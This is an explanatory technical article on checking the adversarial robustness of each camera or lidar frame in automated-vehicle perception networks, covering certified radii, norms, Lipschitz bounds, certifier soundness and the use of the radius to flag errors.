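# Checking the robustness of each camera or lidar frame while an automated vehicle drives

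## What a per-frame robustness check does

Automated vehicles use neural networks to turn each camera image or lidar scan into a description of the scene, for example that a pedestrian stands ahead on the left. (A lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.) The description can be wrong, sometimes because of a change to the image that no person would notice. A per-frame robustness check is an algorithm that runs alongside this perception network while the vehicle drives. For each frame, it tests whether a small change could have altered the network's description. If it cannot rule this out, the vehicle switches to a fallback, such as using another sensor or stopping safely.

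The idea comes from research on image classifiers. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) called formal robustness guarantees absolutely necessary for classifiers in safety-critical systems and gave autonomous driving as their example. Their experiments, like most later ones, used far smaller networks than those used in vehicles.

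### Scores, boundaries and small changes

A computer represents a frame as a long list of numbers, three for every pixel of a color image. A classifier turns this list, usually written x, into one score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. A vehicle's detector also draws a box around each object, but the definitions below apply to the labels. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that for continuous outputs, such as the position of a box, the meaning of robustness depends on the application.

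Every possible frame can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the frame. The classifier divides this space into regions, each with one label. The regions meet at the decision boundary, which *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines as the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. A frame with a large gap between its top two scores can still be close to the boundary, because the scores change very quickly in some parts of the space.

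A weighted sum is the easiest way to see how a tiny change can carry a frame across the boundary. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered n inputs with weights of average size m. If every input shifts by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum moves by ε·m·n. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of 0.007, the sum moves by 10.5, although no single input has moved noticeably. A shift of 0.007 per input, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph of a panda. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

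Random noise of the same size does much less harm, because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel out. A robustness check looks for the worst possible change within a limit, which ordinary sensor noise will rarely produce.

Researchers disagree about whether the weighted sum explains the behavior of deep networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) enlarged pictures of handwritten 3s and 7s to 200 by 200 pixels and found that a linear classifier became no easier to fool, because its ordinary scores grew along with the disturbance. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more often in the direction of an adversarial example than in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption that they are close to linear around an input. A robustness check works the same way whichever explanation is right.

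### The radius, the budget and the norm

Local robustness has a short formal definition. A network F is ε-locally robust at the input x, as Mangal and colleagues put it, if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change, and ε is the perturbation budget, which the engineer chooses in advance. The robustness radius is the largest budget for which the statement still holds. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the radius this way and computes it for single inputs. The budget is the same for every frame, but the radius varies from frame to frame. The definition does not use the true label, so a network can be robust on a frame even if it mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow.

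Most papers use one of two norms. The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single number, so an L-infinity budget lets every pixel change by the full amount at once, while an L2 budget limits their combined change. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, used an L2 budget of 0.3 on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget permits a change of 0.3 in one pixel, or of about 0.011 in all 784, which is fewer than three of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. Budgets of this size describe faint disturbances. A rotated object falls outside them, as Mangal and colleagues acknowledge, although its label stays the same.

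For a linear classifier, we can calculate the radius by hand. Suppose the input has two numbers and the score is s(x) = w·x + b, with w = (3, 4). A positive score means "obstacle" and a negative one means "clear road", so the boundary is the line where s = 0. If the current frame has s = 2, its radius is its distance from that line, which is |s|/‖w‖ = 2/√(3² + 4²) = 0.4.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the L2 distance to the line as |s| divided by the L2 norm of w. That norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the radius is 2/5 = 0.4. The shortest step to the line is (−0.24, −0.32), which has length 0.4 and lowers the score by 0.72 + 1.28 = 2. In L-infinity, both numbers may fall by the same amount r, which lowers the score by 3r + 4r = 7r, so the score reaches zero at r = 2/7, or about 0.29.

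With a budget of 0.3, the same frame and classifier pass the check in L2 but fail it in L-infinity. The L-infinity budget allows more perturbations because it covers a square whose corners lie 0.42 from the center. A radius is therefore meaningless unless its norm is stated, and comparing radii in different norms is meaningless too.

With more than two classes, the calculation runs once for each rival class, using the differences in score and in weights between the predicted class and that rival. The smallest result is the radius.

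### Why deep networks need lower bounds

The formula works because a linear score has the same slope everywhere, but a deep network's slope depends on the input. Most of the networks in this literature use ReLU neurons, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As the frame changes within the budget, some neurons stay on, some stay off, and the rest can switch. Each neuron that can switch doubles the number of on/off combinations to consider, so thirty of them give more than a billion.

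This is probably unavoidable in general. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, note that verifying the robustness of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. They also prove a limit on approximation for changes measured in the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. Unless a central conjecture of computer science is false, no method whose running time grows only moderately can guarantee a result within a factor of about ln n of the true radius, where n is the number of neurons. Liu and colleagues found that an exact yes or no for one input and one budget took 11 seconds on average on a network of about 100 neurons.

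Fast methods compute a provable lower bound on the radius rather than its exact value. If the bound is at least as large as the budget, so is the radius, and the method certifies the frame. The simplest bound uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input. For each class other than the predicted one, the method divides the gap between the two classes' scores by the limit on how fast that gap can shrink. The smallest quotient is a lower bound on the radius. Hein and Andriushchenko proved a version in which the limit has to hold only near the frame, and a theorem in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers a single constant for the whole network.

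In the linear example, the Lipschitz constant in L2 is exactly 5, so the bound equals the true radius of 0.4. For a deep network, an algorithm can usually establish only an overestimate of the constant. If the estimate in the example were 10, the bound would drop to 2/10 = 0.2, and the frame would fail a check at a budget of 0.3 even though its true radius is 0.4.

How loose the bounds are depends heavily on the method and the network. Hein and Andriushchenko obtained Lipschitz limits up to eight times smaller by bounding the slope near the input instead of everywhere. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' bounds were two to three times smaller than the exact values. Liu and colleagues found that the nonzero approximate radii for their 100-neuron network were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. After several days of computing, they still had no exact radii for a somewhat larger network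 that also only reads digits. For networks of that size or larger, including any that a vehicle would use, the looseness of a bound is mostly unknown.

### Sound and complete certifiers

A certifier is the algorithm that attempts the proof. Mangal and colleagues call it sound if every certificate it issues is true, and complete if it fails an input only when a change within the budget would alter the answer. The fast methods give up completeness and keep soundness. That is the right choice for a vehicle, because an incomplete certifier raises unnecessary alarms, while an unsound one issues certificates that can't be trusted. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input, also weakens soundness, because its certificates hold only at a set confidence level.

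The code for a sound certification method can still contain bugs, however. Tobler and colleagues found one in how an earlier certifier computed Lipschitz constants. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which leaves the true constants essentially unchanged, until the program returned constants that were far too small. It then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test digits were both correctly classified and certified at a budget of 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified digits, the researchers found a change within that budget that altered the classifier's answer. A separate bug certified any input whose scores were all equal, even though such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary.

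They wrote a replacement and proved its code correct with Dafny, a program verifier. But the proof treats the network's own arithmetic as exact, whereas a real network rounds its numbers at every step.

### From frame to fallback

The check adds one decision to the processing of each frame. The sensor delivers the frame, the network computes its scores and picks an answer, and the certifier tests that answer against the budget. If the test succeeds, the answer goes to the planning software. If it fails for any reason, the check raises an alarm and the fallback takes over. Mangal and colleagues describe this as a modified network that returns F(x) when the certifier succeeds and otherwise returns ⊥, meaning that it abstains. Some designs build ⊥ into the network as an extra output class, and the construction in *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) adds little computation to the network's normal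 pass.

Much of the work can be done before the vehicle drives. The certifier of Tobler and colleagues computes its Lipschitz limits once, after training. For each new input, it only multiplies the budget by these limits and compares the results with the gaps between scores, which takes nine comparisons for ten classes. The check also doesn't need to compute the radius, only to determine whether it is at least as large as the budget. Finding the radius takes a search that repeats the check with different budgets, about nine times at the precision that Liu and colleagues chose.

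The certifier does not determine what the system does after an alarm. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, observe that a spam filter and a vehicle's obstacle detection will need very different fallbacks. A spam filter can hold a doubtful message for a person to read, but a vehicle is still moving when the alarm is raised.

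Lorenz and colleagues also distinguish between two uses of the same algorithm. In offline certification, engineers run the certifier on a test set before deployment to get a percentage that describes the network's average robustness. This percentage applies on the road only to the extent that road conditions resemble the test set. Online certification runs on each input during operation and gives a verdict on that input alone. Most published figures are from offline certification, but they can still show how an online check would behave if its inputs resembled the test set.

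### Four possible outcomes

A certificate covers whether an answer stays the same but not whether it is correct, so each frame has one of four outcomes. The percentages in the table are calculated by subtraction from the results of Tobler and colleagues for MNIST, at an L2 budget of 0.3, and for CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel color photographs in ten classes), at an L2 budget of 0.141.

| Outcome | Check | Network's answer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
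|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified and correct | certificate | right | 95.40% | 35.95% |
| Certified error | certificate | wrong | 0.34% | 10.17% |
| False alarm | alarm | right | 3.00% | 21.75% |
| Caught error | alarm | wrong | 1.26% | 32.13% |

Only a test with known labels can fill in such a table. On the road, the vehicle has to act on whether an answer was certified, without being able to check whether it is correct. That would work well on MNIST, where about one certified answer in 280 is wrong, but on CIFAR-10 more than one in five is wrong. The CIFAR-10 network is weak, with an accuracy of only 57.7%, and Tobler and colleagues' certifier accepts only simple, fully connected ReLU networks. A CIFAR-10 picture also consists of only 3,072 numbers, compared with some six million in a high-definition camera frame. The percentages therefore illustrate the four outcomes but can't be used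 to predict how often each would occur in a vehicle.

An alarm can also have two different causes, which the table does not separate. There may be a real decision boundary within the budget, or the boundary may be farther away and the bound too loose to prove it. In Tobler and colleagues' MNIST experiment, for example, the certifier could not certify 4.26% of the test digits. Several standard attacks found a change within the budget that altered the answer for about 2.5% of all digits, so those alarms pointed to a real boundary. For the remaining 1.72%, they had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

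Both causes can produce a false alarm, since a correctly classified frame may well lie next to a real boundary. A tighter certifier or more computing time can remove alarms caused by a loose bound. If the boundary really is close, a better certifier will raise the same alarm, and only a different network or a smaller budget would remove it.

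## The case for certifying every prediction in operation

For a decade, researchers have trained neural networks to withstand known attacks, and other researchers have then found stronger ones. Mangal and colleagues argue that proofs can end this cycle, because a certificate covers every change to the input up to a set size, including changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet. They argue for using such proofs in the laboratory and, where the certifier is fast enough, on each prediction of a deployed network. They concede that companies still deploy networks that are easy to fool and that few companies use certified defenses.

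### Training, testing and driving

Mangal and colleagues distinguish three stages of a network's life at which a certifier can be used. In certified training, engineers build the certifier into the training loss, so that the network learns weights for which proofs tend to succeed. Post-training certification, also called offline certification, measures the verified robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. The third stage, inference-time certification, is the online check.

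The case for the online check depends on certified training. A certifier fast enough for online use relies on loose bounds, which often fail to prove robustness unless the network has been trained to suit them. For a small network without such training, leading methods could take up to five minutes per image and still give a conclusive result for at most 80% of the images. A manufacturer would therefore have to train a new perception network for the purpose rather than add a certifier to its existing one.

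Mangal and colleagues favor certifiers that use Lipschitz constants because such certifiers leave little to compute for each frame. Tobler and colleagues' certifier takes about 8 milliseconds per answer on a laptop regardless of the network's size, although they tested it only on small image classifiers.

### What a certificate guarantees

Let x be the frame that reaches the network and x₀ the frame the sensor would have delivered without disturbance. The vehicle has only x. Suppose the certifier certifies x at budget ε and the disturbance was no larger than ε.

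By definition, the certificate guarantees that F gives the same answer for every frame within ε of x. The undisturbed frame x₀ is one of them, because ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε. Therefore F(x₀) = F(x), and the disturbance did not change the answer.

This short proof assumes nothing about the size of the network or the data on which it trained, so it applies to a vehicle's classifier as well as to one that reads digits. Mangal and colleagues state it as a theorem about the checked network F⊥, which abstains (⊥) whenever the certifier fails. For every input x,

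F⊥(x) ≠ ⊥ ⟹ x is not an adversarial example.

An adversarial example here is a frame within ε of some original frame to which the network gives a different answer.

The theorem also means that, for any two frames no more than ε apart, the checked network gives the same answer to both or abstains on at least one. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) define global robustness this way in *Position*. A classifier that uses more than one label and never abstains can't have this property, because two frames on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close.

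The guarantee holds only if the certifier is sound. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* showed that the certification procedure for one kind of ensemble, which consults its networks in turn, was unsound. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) exploited rounding errors in software to find adversarial examples inside certified radii, with success rates above 50% for random linear classifiers and 15% for a network trained on MNIST.

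The assumption about the size of the disturbance is harder to ensure. The vehicle never sees x₀, so it cannot measure how far x has moved from it. Cullen and colleagues base much of their criticism on this problem. A disturbance that exceeds the budget can move a frame across the boundary and far enough into the wrong region that the frame still receives a certificate. They add that a classifier that gives the same answer to every input would certify all of them and still be useless. Lorenz and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that an online certificate can guarantee that nobody manipulated the input. A manipulated frame can pass the check, and the certificate guarantees only that a manipulation within the budget did not change the answer.

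The two camps also disagree about which outcome of the check is informative. Mangal and colleagues attach a guarantee to a pass but none to a failure, which may come from a loose bound. Cullen and colleagues argue that only the absence of a certificate is reliable enough to act on. They differ because Mangal and colleagues assume that the attacker stays within the budget, and Cullen and colleagues do not. Cullen and colleagues' argument weakens the case for an online check in a vehicle less than it first seems to, since the check's main job is to trigger a fallback when the proof fails.

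A certified answer can still be wrong under either position. Mangal and colleagues cite earlier work on vision-guided systems in which networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate on inputs where they were locally robust. That is a correlation in particular networks, and the theorem doesn't depend on it or imply it.

### Why an undisturbed frame needs twice the radius

The guarantee covers frames that pass the check. It does not ensure that a harmlessly disturbed frame will pass.

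A disturbance of size ε can move the undisturbed frame x₀ straight toward the decision boundary and reduce its radius from r to r − ε. The disturbed frame still has to pass a check at ε, so r must be at least 2ε. If the answer changes at some point less than 2ε from x₀, the frame halfway to that point is within ε of both, and a sound certifier must refuse it. An incomplete certifier may refuse some frames even when the radius is 2ε.

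The frame in the previous section's linear classifier example had a score of 2 and an L2 radius of 0.4, and it passed a check at a budget of 0.3. Each 0.1 of movement toward the boundary lowers the score by 0.5.

| Disturbance toward the boundary | Network's answer | Check at a budget of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1 | obstacle | pass |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | obstacle | alarm |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | clear road | alarm |
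| more than 0.7 | clear road | pass |

If there really is an obstacle, the alarms in the second row are false, and they begin at a third of the budget. To pass under every disturbance up to 0.3, the frame would need a radius of 0.6, or a score of 3. Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, used such disturbances to make certified classifiers reject inputs they would otherwise have classified correctly.

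But the check also protects against disturbances larger than its budget. The wrong answer passes only after the disturbance exceeds 0.7, the sum of the radius r and the budget ε. The same limit of r + ε applies to deep networks. The answer is constant within r of the undisturbed frame and, if the received frame passes, within ε of the received frame. When the frames are less than r + ε apart, these regions overlap, so the answers must agree. The last row of the table is the certified adversarial example that Cullen and colleagues describe.

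The doubled radius also requires the classes to be farther apart. Mangal and colleagues assume that natural inputs with different labels lie at least 2ε apart, and they cite evidence that standard image collections satisfy this. They argue that accuracy and robustness do not conflict under that assumption. However, for every natural frame to have a radius of 2ε, frames with different labels must be about 4ε apart. A network could therefore meet their condition and still raise alarms on slightly disturbed frames that it classifies correctly.

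### Whether detection could be cheaper

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that casts doubt on most claims that altered frames are easier to detect than to classify correctly. If detection were easier, a vehicle could skip the proof and use a simple statistical test for tampering.

Tramèr's detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on an input at distance ε if it classifies the undisturbed input correctly and, for every altered copy within ε, either gives the correct label or rejects. Suppose the detector errs on a share α of undisturbed inputs, counting rejections as errors, and is not robust at ε on a share β. Tramèr proves that we can then construct a classifier that never rejects, errs on at most α of undisturbed inputs, and is not robust at ε/2 on at most β.

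The constructed classifier runs the detector on the received input and keeps its label if the detector accepts. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches for any input within ε/2 that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. If the detector is robust on the undisturbed input, the search must succeed, because the undisturbed input lies within ε/2 of the received one and the detector accepts it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the undisturbed input, and within that distance the detector never gives a wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

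The theorem doesn't yield a practical classifier, because the search is intractable for a deep network. But it does show that a strong detector can in principle be turned into a strong classifier without more training data. Tramèr argues that current robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power, though he acknowledges that the question is open. If he is right, a claim of computationally efficient, robust detection at ε is about as surprising as a claim of robust classification at ε/2.

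He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy against L2 changes of up to 2.9. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. The claims for an MNIST detector covered changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of another class, so an attacker could often have replaced the digit with a different one. Most of the evaluations had used a fixed set of attacks rather than attacks designed against the detector, and later work broke several of these defenses.

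A second theorem goes in the opposite direction, building a detector from a classifier. If the classifier fails to be robust at ε/2 on a share β of inputs, the detector fails to be robust at ε on at most that share. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified neighbor within ε/2. This is the online check with a budget of ε/2, and it protects up to ε, the sum of radius and budget from the table above. Tramèr notes that a certifier can approximate this check but will reject some robust inputs.

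Results for certified systems agree closely with the theory. One classifier reached 39% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255 in each input number, which implies that a slow detector exists with the same accuracy at 8/255. Other researchers built a fast certified detector that reached 37% at 8/255. An online check is therefore limited by the network's own robustness.

Tramèr's theorem concerns the worst possible change to an input within a given distance. It does not settle whether a test that takes little compute can recognize fog or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, since no adversary chooses those inputs. It also does not cover adversarial patches, such as stickers on a road sign, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not behave like a distance.

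### What a test-set percentage leaves open

Many researchers report only an offline robustness figure. In an early example, *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang trained a small network on MNIST and proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise its test error above 35%.

Mangal and colleagues give the general form of such a guarantee. Let D be the source of undisturbed inputs, and let D′ be any source that results when an adversary moves each input by at most ε. If the true labels are constant within ε of every natural input, and differently labeled inputs are at least 2ε apart, then

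VRA(F, D) ≤ Acc(F, D′).

VRA is the verified robust accuracy and Acc is the ordinary accuracy. No adversary within the budget can push the network's accuracy below its VRA. A test set gives only an estimate of VRA, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the error. Tobler and colleagues measured a VRA of 95.40% on 10,000 digits, so the true value is at least 94.2% with 95% confidence.

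That figure is an average over future inputs from the same source, so it does not identify the frames on which the network is fragile. On the road, these frames may well be clustered, because successive camera frames resemble one another and a fragile view of a pedestrian can last for many of them. The network could fail on every frame in one tunnel and still have a good average over a year of driving.

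The average also becomes unreliable when the data change. Lorenz and colleagues showed an extreme case by planting a hidden trigger in networks during training. With 1% of the training data poisoned, adding the trigger to inputs reduced the certified share by up to 95 percentage points, and an evaluation without the trigger could not reveal the problem. The experiment used a deliberate attack on image classifiers, so it gives no estimate of the effect of a change of season or city. It does show that a network can score well offline and have almost no robustness in operation. An online check would have raised alarms on the inputs with the trigger, because its result doesn't depend on where an input came from.

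There is still a reasonable case for relying on offline figures. A test set has labels, so engineers can count the answers that are both certified and correct, which no online check can do. They also have no deadline, so they can use slower certifiers with tighter bounds. Undisturbed test frames need a radius of only ε, whereas an online check needs 2ε to avoid alarms under disturbance. The online check also doesn't make the network's answers more robust. If certified training has produced a network that almost always has a sufficient radius, checking every frame adds little, and skipping the check avoids having to decide what the vehicle should do after an alarm.

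These arguments would be convincing for a network with a verified robust accuracy close to 100% on data that matched driving conditions. Existing networks are far from that, even on easy data. On CIFAR-10, Tobler and colleagues' certifier failed on more than half of the test pictures. An online check can identify such pictures during operation, which an offline percentage cannot do. However, it cannot replace offline testing, and a certificate may be a less reliable sign that the answer is right after the data shifts.

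### Faint disturbances, rain and dirt

Most disturbances that trouble a vehicle's camera are not small in any norm. Raising every channel value in a CIFAR-10 image by one 8-bit step produces a change with an L2 norm of 0.22, which exceeds the perturbation budget of 0.141 that Tobler and colleagues used. A smear that changes 1% of the pixels by half the brightness range has an L2 norm of about 2.8, twenty times the budget. Rain, glare and dirt can easily cause larger changes.

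Cullen and colleagues object that certificates in one norm may give little protection even against changes measured in another. Mangal and colleagues say critics usually call the norm-bounded adversary both too weak, because real attackers don't keep their changes within a set limit, and too strong, because it can alter every pixel at will. On a vehicle, controlling every pixel would probably require access to the data between the camera and the network, and an attacker with that access could replace the whole picture.

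Proponents of certification reply that norm robustness is a minimum requirement. A network that changes its answer because of an imperceptible change must be using features that no person would consider relevant, and such a network is unlikely to handle rain well. They also argue that nobody can write a general definition of "looks the same to a person" that a certifier could use. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks. They also cite studies in which better norm robustness came with better robustness to other changes.

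This is a persuasive argument about which networks to build, but a much weaker one for checking every frame. A network can meet a minimum requirement and still fail in heavy rain, and a certificate for a rainy frame establishes only that faint changes to that frame wouldn't change the network's answer. It doesn't show that the network would have given the same answer in dry weather, because the dry frame differs from the rainy one by far more than the budget allows. The cited improvements in other kinds of robustness might justify certified training, but they don't make a single frame's certificate evidence of robustness to rain.

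Some larger changes do allow proofs, if a few numbers describe them. A rotation, unlike mud on a lens, can be described by a single angle, so a certifier can bound the angle instead of the pixels. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) certified correct answers under rotations of up to 30 degrees either way for 30.4% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. That figure is for offline certification, and certifying online is harder. When a norm bounds the change, the region around the received frame automatically contains the original. Fischer, Baader and Vechev, in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that this fails for rotations, because a rotated picture has to fit back onto the pixel grid, and rotating it back does not restore the original exactly. They solved the problem by computing limits on every pixel of the possible originals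 and allowing for the resulting error in the proof.

Another approach is to certify the driving decision instead of the network's output. In *Certified Control*, the vehicle's main controller assembles evidence from its sensors that a proposed action is safe, and a small independent monitor checks that evidence before the vehicle acts. *Certified Control* implements the idea in simulation and on a small racecar, including a version for lidar. This check bears more directly on road safety, but it requires defining what counts as evidence of safety for each kind of action, whereas a robustness check needs only a norm and a budget.

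## The case for using the radius as a warning of error

A perception network also makes mistakes on undisturbed frames. A second view is that the robustness radius can help find these mistakes, because networks tend to give wrong answers close to a decision boundary. A small radius is then a reason to distrust the answer, much as a low confidence score would be. This link is statistical, so the radius does not prove whether an answer is right or wrong. The warning's value therefore depends on how well the radius separates right answers from wrong ones in experiments, and on whether a signal that takes less computation does it just as well.

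The check can stay the same, with the threshold on the radius as its perturbation budget, but engineers choose that budget differently. Under the first view they base it on how large a disturbance they expect, and under the second they pick the value that best separates right from wrong answers on labeled data.

### Why wrong answers tend to lie near a boundary

Suppose a network labels a handwritten 9 as an 8. Its radius at that picture can't exceed the distance to the nearest picture that it labels as anything other than 8. If the network labels most 9s correctly, one of those is probably close to the mislabeled 9, and the boundary has to pass between the two. A typical 8 that the network labels correctly is surrounded mostly by other 8s, so the boundary can be much farther away.

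An experiment in *MiniFool* (Flek, Janik and colleagues, 2025) supports this. The paper's attack is designed to change a network's answer without aiming for any particular new one. When applied to MNIST digits that the network had misread, it changed about 80% of the labels to the correct one, although there were nine alternatives. In a comparison of about 200 misread digits with 200 correctly read ones, the network's confidence in its original answer fell much faster for the misread digits.

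A small radius is still weak evidence of an error on any single frame. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out that a fragility score can't be used to determine whether an input is misclassified, since a fragile input may lie on either side of the boundary. For example, two pictures of a 9 that lie 0.01 from the same boundary, one on each side, have the same radius, but the network classifies only one of them correctly. The radius is informative because errors are more common near boundaries than elsewhere, but correct answers may outnumber errors even there.

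### Radii of right and wrong answers on digits

Liu, Chen, Miné and Wang proposed this use of the radius in 2020. They used ERAN, a verifier that tests whether a network's answer is constant within a given L-infinity budget, and found the radius by binary search. The search starts with the interval from 0 to 0.256 and tests its midpoint. If ERAN proves robustness at the midpoint, the midpoint becomes the new lower end, and otherwise it becomes the new upper end. The search stops when the interval is shorter than 0.001 and returns the lower end. ERAN has a complete mode, which gives nearly exact radii, and a faster incomplete mode, which gives lower bounds.

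Liu and colleagues sorted inputs into six categories: correctly classified pictures, natural errors, and four kinds of successful adversarial examples. Two of the four kinds came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by a fixed amount, here 0.1 or 0.05, in one step. The other two came from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and HopSkipJump, which also looks for a small change but uses only the network's outputs. The table gives average lower bounds on the radius for three of the 34 networks, with ten inputs in each category.

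| Network and accuracy | Correct | Natural error | FGSM 0.1 | FGSM 0.05 | Carlini-Wagner | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 95.82% | 0.0227 | 0.0056 | 0.0091 | 0.0066 | 0.0020 | 0.0009 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 98.62% | 0.0175 | 0.0064 | 0.0055 | 0.0032 | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 73.66% | 0.0017 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

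On all 34 networks, correct answers had a larger average radius than natural errors. It was two to four times as large on most of the MNIST networks, and the gap was smaller on CIFAR-10. Attacks that look for the smallest change produced inputs with the smallest radii, as expected, because they stop just after crossing the boundary.

FGSM is different because its step has a fixed length. On CIFAR-10, a step of 0.1 is about 60 times the average certified radius of a correctly classified picture, so it can carry the picture deep into the wrong region. Liu and colleagues found that the radius could barely distinguish the resulting examples from valid inputs. They blame the network's low accuracy, which they think leaves large holes for adversarial examples. The step length probably contributes too, since on the fully connected MNIST network the larger FGSM step produced examples with larger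 radii than the smaller one did.

All these networks are tiny, and more recent work on computing radii still uses the same test pictures. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) speeds up the search by reusing what the verifier learned at larger budgets, and tests this by computing radii for 1,000 MNIST digits, again to a precision of 0.001.

### Choosing a threshold

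Liu and colleagues counted how many inputs to the convolutional MNIST network fell below each of eight thresholds. Each column of the table corresponds to one threshold, and each cell gives the percentage rejected among the first 100 inputs of a category, followed by the percentage rejected among 100 random ones.

| Category | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
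| Correct | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 4 | 8 / 7 | 13 / 16 | 24 / 28 |
| Natural error | 14 / 14 | 28 / 29 | 49 / 48 | 66 / 69 | 75 / 80 | 89 / 90 | 97 / 95 | 100 / 100 |
| FGSM 0.1 | 17 / 13 | 42 / 38 | 62 / 59 | 88 / 79 | 95 / 97 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| FGSM 0.05 | 27 / 24 | 57 / 56 | 87 / 79 | 100 / 95 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 48 / 47 | 77 / 79 | 89 / 89 | 96 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
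| HopSkipJump | 91 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

A radius threshold of 0.01 corresponds to about two and a half brightness steps in an 8-bit image. In the first sample, this threshold caught 75% of the natural errors and rejected only 3% of the correct answers.

These rates look less impressive given how rare errors are. The network misreads about 138 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. At a threshold of 0.01, the check would catch about 104 of these errors and would also reject about 296 correct answers. The error rate among accepted answers would fall from 1.38% to about 0.36%, but roughly three in four alarms would be false.

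The samples are also small. With three rejections in 100, the true false-alarm rate could be from under 1% to over 8%. The random sample does little to confirm the result for natural errors, because the test set contains only about 138 of them, so two samples of 100 must share at least 62.

### The sliding-window test

Liu and colleagues worried that an attacker who knew the threshold could look for adversarial examples with large radii. They therefore added a second test, based on their observation that the radii of correctly classified inputs often seemed to follow a normal distribution. The system keeps a window of 50 recent inputs presumed valid. It accepts a new input if its radius is at least 0.014, or if adding it to the window doesn't sharply lower the p-value of a standard test for normality.

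Liu and colleagues tried the test on 100 valid inputs, one natural error and 400 adversarial examples. When the inputs arrived one group at a time, the test rejected every adversarial example and the natural error, along with three valid inputs. It did much worse when the inputs arrived in random order. The reported averages are 5 rejected valid inputs and 28 adversarial examples, but it is unclear whether the test caught only 28 of the 400 or missed 28. Either way, the normality condition caused the misses, because the threshold of 0.014 alone would have rejected all the invalid inputs, along with 13 valid ones.

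Random order is closer to what a vehicle would meet, since errors on the road are mixed in with correct answers. Consecutive frames also resemble one another, so their radii are not independent. The evidence that the radii follow a normal distribution was already weak. Liu and colleagues took a p-value above 0.05 as a sign of normality, but such a value only means that 100 radii gave no clear evidence against it, and several of their networks failed even this test.

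### Traffic signs

The evidence closest to driving comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) trained four networks on the first ten classes of a German traffic-sign collection. Two were fully connected, with 210 and 610 neurons and accuracies of about 85%. The other two shared a convolutional design with 4,852 neurons. The one with ordinary training reached 92.7% accuracy, and the one trained on adversarial examples reached 90.8%. The researchers then ran GPUPoly, a fast incomplete certifier, on 4,800 pictures at many L-infinity budgets.

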